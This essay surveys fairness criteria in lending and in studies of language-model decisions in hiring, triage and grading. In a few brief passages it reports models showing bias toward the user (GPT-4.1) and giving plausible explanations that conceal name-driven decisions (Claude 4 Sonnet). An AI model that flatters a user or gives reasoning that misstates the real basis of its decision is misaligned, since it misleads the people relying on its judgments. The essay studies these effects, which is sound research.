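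*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the claim that the two rules are equivalent. They can disagree about a particular score. Suppose half of each group lived in each of two neighbourhoods, but everyone would have lived in the other neighbourhood if they had belonged to the other group. A score based on neighbourhood would satisfy demographic parity because it is independent of group, but it would violate counterfactual fairness because every borrower's score would have been different had they belonged to the other group.

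### Deciding which paths are acceptable

Bian and You observe that counterfactual fairness treats every effect of A on the score as illegitimate. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead ask the designer to sort the features that A influences. A resolving variable is one that A influences in a way the designer accepts, while a proxy, in their sense, is one that the designer thinks should not affect the prediction.

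The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. Choice of department explains the overall gap if it is a resolving variable; otherwise, women's lower admission rate still needs a justification.

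The lender also has to judge whether the neighbourhood is a resolving variable. If it isn't, no path from A to the score is acceptable, and everyone gets 12.5 percent. If it is, any score built on the neighbourhood alone passes. That includes the blind model, although 6 of its 11 points come from the group's direct effect. The test checks which features a score uses but not why they have the weights they do.

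To exclude the blind model, the lender must also require that only the neighbourhood's own effect may count. Bian and You describe a broader family of such rules, which block the unacceptable paths while keeping the forecast as close as possible to the data. Blocking the direct path removes the 10 points and leaves the averaged-out model.

| Judgement about the neighbourhood | Score, Z=0 | Score, Z=1 | Gap between groups |
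| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 points |
| Acceptable, but only for its own effect | 10% | 15% | 3 points |
| Acceptable with any weight | 7% | 18% | 6.6 points |

The choice between the first two rows is moral. People who think borrowers shouldn't be penalized for the history of segregated housing will reject the 3 points, while those who think a lender may charge for any real local risk, such as a failing employer nearby, will accept them.

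If the designer treats the neighbourhood as a proxy for the protected attribute, the test is to set the neighbourhood by hand and see whether the distribution of scores changes. Deleting the neighbourhood from the model's inputs may not be enough to pass, because it can influence other features. For example, living in neighbourhood 1 might add β miles to a borrower's commute. Let X be the commuting distance, and let Z be 1 for borrowers in neighbourhood 1 and 0 for everyone else. A lender that uses commuting distance can pass the test by scoring X − βZ, the part of the distance that the neighbourhood doesn't account for. The lender therefore needs to know the neighbourhood to remove its influence.

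Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no statistic computed from the records can always determine whether a score breaks the rule about resolving variables. Their proof reinterprets two diagrams from earlier work by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. The two diagrams can generate identical data and have the same most accurate score, but that score depends only on a resolving variable in one diagram and combines A with a feature that A has influenced in the other. Someone therefore has to supply the diagram, and *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) criticises methods that judge each path separately for taking the diagram as given.

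### The objection that race and sex are not switches

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that "the same person of another race" may describe nobody. Some statisticians deny that race can be a cause at all because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, but Kohler-Hausmann thinks this practical difficulty is irrelevant and the first problem is deeper. The argument below draws on this paper and a later one by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann.

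1. To isolate the effect of something, one must be able to change it, at least in principle, without changing anything it doesn't cause. Each arrow in the diagram must also work separately, so that cutting one leaves the others alone. Researchers call this modularity.
2. Race and sex are social categories, not just bodily traits. The things that a diagram shows as their effects, such as where people live and what they study, are part of what makes them the categories they are.
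3. Nobody can change the parts of something and assume that the whole stays the same. The arrows from race or sex to these features therefore break modularity.
4. If one strips the features away to find the effect of race alone, only a sign is left, such as skin colour or a name.
5. Treating people differently because of a sign is not, by itself, what makes discrimination a distinctive wrong. So discrimination can't be the effect of race alone.

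The title of the 2019 paper refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up and finds that New Yorkers give him newspapers and loans. Murphy changes only his appearance, and only for a day. If he had been white since birth, he would have had a different upbringing, education and sense of humour, and Kohler-Hausmann sees no way to decide which of these to keep the same.

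For the second and third steps, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion as an example. Some Catholics skip Mass, but if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue, being Catholic would mean something else, and we would have no reason to expect it to have the same effects. Likewise, if women applied to mathematics at Berkeley as often as men, mathematics would no longer be a male subject. Asking how Berkeley would treat women in that case may tell us little about Berkeley as it was.

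The fifth step relies on a comparison with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind. This would be discrimination in the usual sense only if society had also sorted people by their earlobes in many other ways.

The objection matters in practice because courts often ask for a comparison with an otherwise identical person. Kohler-Hausmann describes 18 sting operations in New York in which agents recruited people to rob imaginary drug dealers. None of the 95 defendants was white. The court still refused to order the government to disclose how it chose its targets, partly because the defendants could not point to a similar white person whom agents had passed over. Kohler-Hausmann was an expert witness in the case. The more the groups' circumstances differ, the harder it is to find such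 a similar person.

### Replies to the objection

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which one can reject. Mossé and colleagues describe a "thin" view on which only appearance and ancestry make up a person's race, although society makes them matter. On that view, schools and neighbourhoods are ordinary effects of race, and the diagrams are legitimate.

The third step is also stronger for society as a whole than for one applicant. The meaning of belonging to group 1 might well change if every borrower in it moved to neighbourhood 0, but it doesn't change when we imagine a single borrower at a different address.

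The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin reply that the perceived attribute is what changes. The experiment is then on the decision-maker, who sees the applicant as Black or as white at a particular moment. Everything before that moment, including the applicant's schooling, can stay fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference and say that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

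Kohler-Hausmann answers that decision-makers don't perceive race separately from an applicant's other traits. In a city with segregated schools, an employer may read the same high-school diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Testing only the effect of perceived race also excuses the decision-maker from anything that happened before the encounter, as Greiner and Rubin accept. This makes the test almost meaningless for the lender, because a blind model isn't given anyone's group and therefore passes.

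Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for many specific changes, each perhaps possible, even if nobody could make them all together. Mossé and colleagues develop a similar idea by comparing race to a colour. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, we can say that it did so because the object was red or because it was crimson. Both explanations are true, and nobody needs to change the redness separately from the shade. In the same way, race can be a summary of lower-level facts about a person, and it causes an outcome if changing those facts enough to change the person's race would also change the outcome. Modularity then has to hold among the variables at each level, but not between levels.

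This preserves the idea that race is a cause, but not every calculation based on it. If the neighbourhood is part of what it means to belong to group 1, the lender can still say that group 1 defaults 13 points more often, but it can no longer divide that difference into 10 points that come directly from the group and 3 that come through the neighbourhood.

### What a swap test measures

A swap test changes only the stated attribute, or a name that suggests it, and checks whether the decision changes. In the best-known version, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. People with different views of race also disagree about what such an experiment changes.

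| View of race | What changing the name does |
| --- | --- |
| Race matters as perceived | Changes the employer's belief about the applicant |
| Race is a bundle of components | Changes one component, while others may have different effects |
| Names are signals that race produces | Tests one path from race to the decision |
| Race summarises lower-level facts | Changes race, if similar changes would have similar effects |
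| Race can't be isolated (Kohler-Hausmann) | Changes a sign, and with it the meaning of the rest of the résumé |

The callback gap can count as evidence of discrimination under all of these views. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such studies produce this evidence, but argues that they are persuasive because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, not because the studies have isolated race.

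The views differ more over a test that finds no effect. Changing a borrower's name or recorded group doesn't change the blind forecasts, the averaged-out forecasts or the constant score, so all three pass. Yet the gaps between the groups' average forecasts are 6.6, 3 and 0 points respectively. A swap test can't detect effects that reach the decision through features it holds fixed. The audit of Italian car insurance quotes had the same limit.

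Changing only the person's group can also produce a profile that few real people have. Mossé and colleagues point out that if two résumés differ only in the name, one may describe many real white applicants and the other very few Black ones, or none. A difference in callbacks still matters if the auditor thinks those few deserve equal treatment. But to conclude from equal callbacks that the employer doesn't discriminate, the auditor must assume that no other comparison matters, such as one between the schools that Black and white students typically attend.

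Mossé and colleagues argue that whether race works as a single cause is largely an empirical question. An auditor could change "Greg" to "Jamal" on some résumés and "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, on others. If changes like these have similar effects, it makes sense to speak of the effect of race on callbacks. If they don't, the auditor has to decide how much weight to give each one. The experiment can't settle whether a change of university belongs in the comparison, since an employer might defend a preference for Harvard on grounds other than race.

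## Telling a language model to ignore the attribute

A lender could also give each loan application to a language model with an instruction to ignore the applicant's group. This requires no retraining or statistics, so many people try it first.

Telling a language model to ignore an attribute doesn't remove the attribute from the prompt, and the model computes its answer from all the words in the prompt. To obey, the model has to estimate what it would have answered without the attribute, and it has no record of that answer. People are bad at this too. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compare it to hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out can't accurately estimate what they would have predicted beforehand, even when researchers tell them to correct for it.

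There are two ways to check whether a model has followed the instruction. One, the swap test, compares its forecasts for different groups. The other compares those forecasts with the one it makes when the prompt leaves the group out. A model can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a language model has learned the lender's lookup table. For neighbourhood 1, it forecasts a 10 percent risk for group 0, 20 percent for group 1, and 18 percent when the application doesn't mention the group. After the lender tells it to ignore the group, it forecasts 30 percent for both groups. It passes the swap test because the two forecasts are equal, but both are now 12 points away from the 18 percent forecast made without the group. Before the instruction, they were 8 and 2 points away.

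### Early success with Claude 2

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, which had encouraging results. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a language model write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts, and gave them to Claude 2.0.

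They measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". A 50 percent chance of "yes" is 0 in log-odds, and a 73 percent chance is about 1. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and was less favourable to people over 60.

One of the most successful instructions told the model that the prompt included the full profile only because of a technical quirk, and that the law forbade using protected characteristics. It then asked the model to imagine a redacted profile and make the decision it would have made from that. With this instruction, the average difference between groups fell to about 0.15, a gap that would raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 54 percent. The new answers correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model still distinguished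 strong cases from weak ones.

However, the model gave the original answers when it could see the person's race and gender. Tamkin and colleagues didn't report how close the new answers were to the model's answers for an actual redacted profile. The correlation doesn't measure this, because it stays the same if every answer shifts by the same amount.

### Comparing the answers with blind ones

Christian and Mazor made that comparison. They started with the same 70 scenarios and dropped five that didn't work, including one in which "yes" meant suspending the person's account. The original prompts had sometimes described members of different groups in different words, so they rewrote the remaining 65 scenarios to vary only race, gender and the matching grammar. Combining two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blind version of each scenario that left out race and gender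 and called the person "they".

They tested GPT-4.1 and a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones on average, in log-odds.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

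Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking directly for the blind answer moved them furthest. A shift of 1.34 turns a 50 percent chance of "yes" into 79 percent, and a shift of 3.85 turns it into 98 percent. A large shift doesn't always change the decision, though. A model that goes from 99 to 99.9 percent sure has moved by 2.3 and still answers "yes". Some of the increase may come from the added wording, because almost any extra sentence can shift a language model's answers.

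The average gaps between groups shrank somewhat, which fits the earlier result for Claude 2.0. But both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was supposed to ignore gender. Sometimes a model overcorrected. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 initially favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender. The instructions also affected how readily the models said "yes" overall, and under "ignore" both did so more readily than when blind.

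In another version, the conversation contained both the full scenario and a redacted copy, with an instruction to consider only the copy. Race and gender no longer made a significant difference to either model's answers. But the distance from the blind answers was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, about twice or more the distance with no instruction. Like the lender's model that forecast 30 percent for everyone, both models treated the groups alike but didn't give the answers they would have given blind.

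### Letting the model consult a redacted copy

Unlike a person, a language model can query a copy of itself that hasn't been given a particular fact. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The copy receives nothing else from the conversation.

The models didn't use the tool very well on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 used it 24 percent. When told "do not discriminate", they almost never used it. With the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 always removed explicit mentions of race and gender, but it left pronouns such as "he" or "she" in a third of its calls. Qwen did so in 78 percent. Sometimes a model left out the question.

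To test the effect of a proper redaction, the researchers wrote one themselves and put the copy's answer into the conversation. Both models overwhelmingly accepted that answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

This works because the copy never receives the attribute, so it is a form of deletion. A lender that already knows what to redact could send the model the redacted application without the instruction. The tool is more useful when nobody has decided in advance what to hide. It also leaves a record of the copy's input, its output and whether the model's final answer differed from that output.

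That record was informative in a second experiment, where the models had to ignore which side of a dispute the user was on. Both models mostly accepted the copy's verdict, but GPT-4.1 accepted it more often when it favoured the user (83 percent of the time) than when it didn't (76 percent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. That may be too strong, since the difference could just mean that knowing the user's side still influenced the answer. Plain instructions did worse here too. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but when told not to, it became biased against the user.

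### Instructions that make small models worse

In smaller models, an instruction can disrupt the decision altogether. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on invented applicants for jobs and university places. The profiles didn't state anyone's race, but the names suggested it.

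Their bias score takes one set of qualifications, gives it an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name in turn, and measures how much the four decisions vary. (It is the standard deviation of the decisions, counted as 0 or 1, times 100, averaged over many profiles.) A score of 0 means that the name never mattered. The maximum of 50 means that the model always accepted two of the groups and rejected the other two. These are the results for hiring:

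| Instruction | Gemma: bias score | Gemma: change in acceptance rate | LLaMA: bias score | LLaMA: change in acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.55 | – | 26.79 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 20.34 | −20 points | 1.79 | +30 points |
| Do not discriminate, it is illegal | 20.63 | −36 points | 1.30 | +30 points |
| Race and gender must not influence this | 0.00 | −64 points | 0.60 | +30 points |
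| We do not support affirmative action | 0.00 | −64 points | 0.65 | +30 points |

Gemma's bias score more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate. Two other instructions brought the score to zero, but only because they made Gemma reject every candidate. LLaMA accepted almost every candidate, whatever the wording. An employer who looked only at the bias score would think the instruction had worked very well on LLaMA, although the model had stopped choosing between candidates.

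### Job applications with realistic detail

Larger models follow these instructions better in tests that may be too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

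They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from the company's careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The instructions against bias stayed the same, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11 when the prompt described Meta. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

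To test whether the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks deleted it from the prompt. Gaps of similar size remained. Asking the model for a short explanation before its answer removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the model to be highly selective. An employer therefore can't rely on an earlier test of an instruction after changing the rest of the prompt.

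The explanations didn't reveal the bias either. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found none that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering, changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender either. In one example, the model's two explanations each sound reasonable alone, and the bias shows only when they are compared. The model saw the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. It recommended interviewing Williams, whose military and government experience it considered transferable, and rejected Baker partly because of that same experience.

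These tests are simpler than real hiring. They cover one type of job and usually don't include a detailed job description, which might give a model more relevant information to use.

### Emergency triage

Hospitals sort emergency patients by urgency, from level 1 for the most urgent to level 5 for the least. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five language models to assign these levels from short case notes based on real hospital records. They wrote a male and a female version of each of 9,346 cases, with different first names and the same medical details.

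The flip rate is how often switching between the male and female versions changed the urgency level. The direction ratio is the number of flips that gave the woman the lower urgency level divided by the number that gave it to the man, so 1 means no overall preference. One prompt told the models to use only clinical information and not to let demographics influence them. Another, the blind prompt, left out name, age and gender.

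| Model | Flip rate: no instruction | Flip rate: instruction | Flip rate: blind | Direction: no instruction | Direction: instruction | Direction: blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 2.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
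| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The instruction helped Gemini 3 Flash somewhat, because its flips became more balanced without any loss of accuracy. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the strongest bias against women. In GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2, flips became about three to four times as common. Young and Matthews suggest that instructions about fairness can make some models more sensitive to gender by drawing attention to it.

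The blind results cast doubt on that explanation. Without a name, age or gender, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips are probably random variation in the model's answers. Mistral Small 3.2 flipped slightly more often on blind cases than on cases that stated the patient's gender, so its flip rate is not good evidence about the effect of gender. The instruction may have made its answers less stable. The researchers measured random variation directly only for Gemini 3 Flash, which gave a different answer to the same prompt 0.4 percent of the time.

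The direction ratio is better evidence, because random flips should go equally in both directions. By that measure, the instruction did affect GPT-4.1 Nano, which began to rate men as less urgent more often than it did women. With over 3,500 flips, a ratio of 0.80 is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Would stronger models do better?

The triage audit covers the newest models in these experiments, and some of the others are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest current models may follow such instructions better, so the exact figures may not hold for them.

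There is weak evidence that reasoning ability helps. In *Bias after Prompting*, an Apple study, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun and asked which worker the pronoun meant. Models tended to choose stereotypically male jobs for "he" and stereotypically female ones for "she". They tried several debiasing prompts, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. The most successful established method was to ask the question with neutral placeholders first and then again with the original terms. In Llama 3 8B, this cut the average difference between "he" and "she" from about 28 percentage points to 6.

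The same method hardly changed the pattern of stereotypes in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, which do worse on a test of reasoning. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore suggest that better reasoning may make these prompts more effective. But Llama 3 70B had the best reasoning score of the four models, and its pattern of stereotypes also stayed largely the same.

Christian and Mazor argue that estimating how it would answer without seeing the attribute won't necessarily get easier for a model as models improve, because the model doing the estimating and the model being estimated become more complex together. This seems plausible for a model that answers immediately. A model that can use tools doesn't have to estimate this answer if it reliably sends a well-redacted prompt to a copy of itself, and better models should be able to learn to do that.

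### Editing the model's internal state

Engineers can try to remove race from a model's calculations instead of asking the model to ignore it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks edit these lists while the model is running. They do the following at each layer, separately for race and gender.

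1. Run the model on prompts about members of each group, and average the lists for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₀.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much it usually varies, and rescale the whole list to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the groups differ.
3. Find where each group's average falls along that direction, and take the midpoint: b = ½(r₁·u + r₀·u).
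4. Whenever the model processes new text, move each list v to the midpoint: new v = v − (v·u − b)u.

The dot in these formulas means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which gives a list's position along the direction. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the direction u is (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' averages fall at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. A new list (5, 5) falls at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 past the midpoint. Subtracting 3 times u gives (3.2, 2.6), which falls at 4. The edit doesn't change the list's position along any direction at right angles to u.

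The procedure is similar to averaging out the attribute, because it gives everyone the same value for race, halfway between the two groups. It is also related to LEACE, but LEACE's guarantee applies only to the data used to fit it. Karvonen and Marks found their directions with Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios and then applied them to real résumés, so they had to test whether the edit would still work there.

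The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models they tried, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. In another test, the résumés had no names, but each mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges, and the edit mostly removed that preference. College names also carry other information, such as prestige. But the researchers had found the race direction in data that didn't involve these colleges, so the edit's success suggests that the models were inferring race.

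The edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test called MMLU. Two of the models lost less than half a percentage point, but Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 points and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. With the realistic prompts, the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias. But closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise overall acceptance by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed something else as well. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it.

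### When the edit doesn't carry over

Nguyen and Tan had less success with a related method. They looked for where the model represents race by swapping part of its internal state between two applicants. If they had found the right part, the swap should have the same effect on the model's decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma 2B, swapping 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer did this about 85 percent of the time. They then replaced that part of each applicant's state with its average across all races.

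Averaging that part cut Gemma's bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 for university admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 for hiring, and only slightly changed how many people the model accepted. Deleting the part made Gemma reject every job applicant. Averaging also reduced LLaMA's bias in admissions by 32 percent, but it didn't work for hiring.

The part they had found for admissions also worked for hiring, where the score fell from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they wrote the same admissions profiles as bulleted lists, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the bias score fell from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the whole layer had about the same effect, so this is not good evidence that they had isolated race.

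The results might differ because Karvonen and Marks used much larger models and edited every layer at every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt. Either way, a company would need to retest the edit whenever it changed its model or prompt format.

### What a blind answer still contains

Christian and Mazor treat a model's answer to a redacted prompt as the fair answer. A model that meets this standard behaves like a blind model, so it has the same proxy effects. A language model may well have learned such effects, because much of its training text describes people without mentioning their race.

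Redaction also leaves other clues in place, as it did in the anonymised résumés, and the fresh copy receives them unless someone removes them. The college test shows that a single line about an alumni group can affect a decision. Editing the internal state can reduce the effect of proxies that nobody has listed, as it did with the college names. However, a small gap between groups doesn't show that each remaining feature has the right weight.

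Even perfect obedience would also mean different things under the different instructions. For a borrower in the lender's neighbourhood 1, "what would you have forecast if you didn't know the group?" has one correct answer, 18 percent. A model could satisfy "do not discriminate" by giving both groups 18 percent, the averaged-out forecast of 15 percent, or the constant 12.5 percent. "Ignore the group" could mean any of these. Distance from the blind answer is a fair test of the first instruction, but a model could follow a reasonable reading of the others and still score badly. This ambiguity might explain part of the distances that Christian and Mazor found, but not the worst result, because that came from the instruction to give the blind answer.

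### When a model should take the group into account

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups, and an instruction to ignore the group can make a model get them wrong. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of military conscription in the United States, which applies only to men. A synagogue may also restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates, although most employers can't hire by religion.

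A set of 16,000 multiple-choice questions covers law, religion, employment, asylum and harmful stereotypes. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest. Some questions are factual, while others, such as whether a costume is cultural appropriation, depend on values that not everyone shares. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B had nearly perfect scores on two standard fairness tests, but they rarely got more than 75 percent on the new measures based on these questions.

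Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research, including one very similar to the instruction that had worked well on Claude 2.0. In nearly every case, the three models they tested became worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The effect was larger for questions about values, but those scores depend partly on the researchers' own view of the right answer, so the factual errors are stronger evidence.

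A hiring tool doesn't need to answer questions about conscription, so it makes sense to limit the instruction to the hiring decision. But a general-purpose assistant that always has such an instruction would make these mistakes. Prompts that instead encouraged models to notice differences between groups helped them recognise real ones, but also led them to make distinctions where the groups should have been treated alike.

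Medicine is a harder case because the protected attribute can matter to the decision. The benchmark doesn't cover medical decisions, but Wang and colleagues cite evidence that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting racial disparities. In the triage audit, all five models agreed less with hospital staff without the patient's name, age and gender. Agreement fell slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and sharply for Nemotron 3 Super. Young and Matthews point out that age is relevant to triage, so removing it may account for some of the drop. They also excluded 22 cases from the comparison, such as pregnancies and prostate problems, because changing the patient's sex would have made no medical sense.

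Using a patient's sex can either improve or bias the triage of heart attacks. Young and Matthews cite a study which found that women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age. A good triage model might therefore treat a 45-year-old woman with chest pain as more urgent than a man with the same symptoms, which would worsen its flip rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to do the reverse. Among the chest pain cases where changing the patient's sex changed its answer, it rated the woman as less urgent 91 times and the man 10 times. Making the model ignore sex would remove that bias, but it would also prevent the model from using sex when that helps.

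## Scoring a proof: tasks where the correct answer does not depend on the person

In triage, a patient's sex can matter because the case notes leave things out. A mathematical proof is different, because everything that makes it valid or invalid is on the page. Let X be the text of a proof, A its author's group and Y its validity, which is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one. For every text x and group a,

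P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a) = P(Y=1 | X=x) = 0 or 1

The first equality is conditional independence, which the lender would meet if the group effect were zero instead of 10 points. The second is stronger, and the lender would not meet it even with no group effect, because some borrowers with identical files would default and others would repay. Proofs meet it because two copies of the same proof are either both valid or both invalid.

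The correct mark for a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a perfectly accurate grader ignores the author even when the name is on the page. If a grader gives the same proof different marks under different names, at least one mark is wrong, and correcting it makes the grading both fairer and more accurate. The lender can't improve both fairness and accuracy by giving the same forecast to borrowers from different groups with otherwise identical files, because their correct forecasts differ.

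A perfect grader gives a proof the same mark whether the author's group is deleted or averaged out, the name is swapped, or the grader is told to ignore the group. Its marks can still violate independence. Suppose that 60 percent of the proofs from group 0 are valid and 40 percent of those from group 1, perhaps because the groups had different teachers. A perfect grader passes those same percentages, so the marks carry information about the group. To equalise the pass rates, the grader would have to pass invalid proofs or fail valid ones, and by Zhao and Gordon's bound the two groups' error rates would add up to at least 20 percentage points. A perfect grader can also violate counterfactual fairness, if that criterion asks what proof a student would have written as a member of the other group. Someone who objects to the difference in pass rates is objecting to what happened before anyone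 wrote a proof, which marking can't change.

### Formal and informal proofs

Checking a proof with a program such as Lean is the extreme case. The author writes every step in a formal language, and the program checks each one against fixed rules of logic that make no reference to the author. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Lean community certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but the answer doesn't depend on the author either.

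Most proofs are in ordinary language and skip steps, so graders need a rule about what an author may leave out. The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs by language models, used a stated standard for acceptable omissions and flagged fewer than 3 percent of the proofs as uncertain. The correct mark still depends on the text and the standard, not on who wrote the proof.

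Experts disagree more when they award partial credit. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and planted errors in correct solutions. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 85 percent of the time. None of the 20 language models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

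### What an imperfect grader can learn from the author

Real graders make mistakes, and for them the contrast with lending is a matter of degree. Suppose that a check gives the right verdict on 80 percent of proofs, whether or not they are valid and whichever group wrote them. If p is the share of a group's proofs that are valid and q is the accuracy of the check, then

P(valid | pass) = pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q))

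This is 0.48/0.56, or 86 percent, for group 0 and 0.32/0.44, or 73 percent, for group 1. The table also gives the results for failed proofs and for a check that is right 99 percent of the time.

| What the grader knows | Chance of validity, group 0 | Chance of validity, group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 60% | 40% |
| Passed an 80% check | 86% | 73% |
| Failed an 80% check | 27% | 14% |
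| Passed a 99% check | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| Failed a 99% check | 1.5% | 0.7% |

With the weaker check, the author's group still helps predict whether a passed proof is valid. It stands in for errors the grader may have missed, just as the borrower's group stood in for causes of default that the lender hadn't recorded. If the groups are the same size, a grader who ignores the group gives every passed proof an 80 percent chance of being valid, which is right on average but wrong for each group, like the blind model's forecasts. Better checking removes most of the reason to consider the author's group, because the difference between the groups in the chance that a proof is valid falls from 20 points before any check to 13 after the weaker one and less than 1 after the stronger one.

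The temptation to use the group also depends on what the grader has to decide. A grader who only wants to get as many verdicts right as possible does best by following the check for everyone, provided it is right more than 60 percent of the time. Below that, the base rates predict correctness better than the check does, and the most accurate policy is to pass everyone in group 0 and fail everyone in group 1 without reading the proofs. A grader who wants to be 80 percent sure before passing a proof has a reason to use the group even with the 80 percent check, because a proof that passes the check meets that standard only if it comes from group 0.

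But a grader can always check a proof again. If a second check that is 80 percent accurate also passes the proof, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the chances that the proof is valid rise to 96 and 91 percent. A third such pass raises them to 99 and 98 percent. By contrast, a lender who rereads a loan file learns nothing new about whether the borrower will lose their job.

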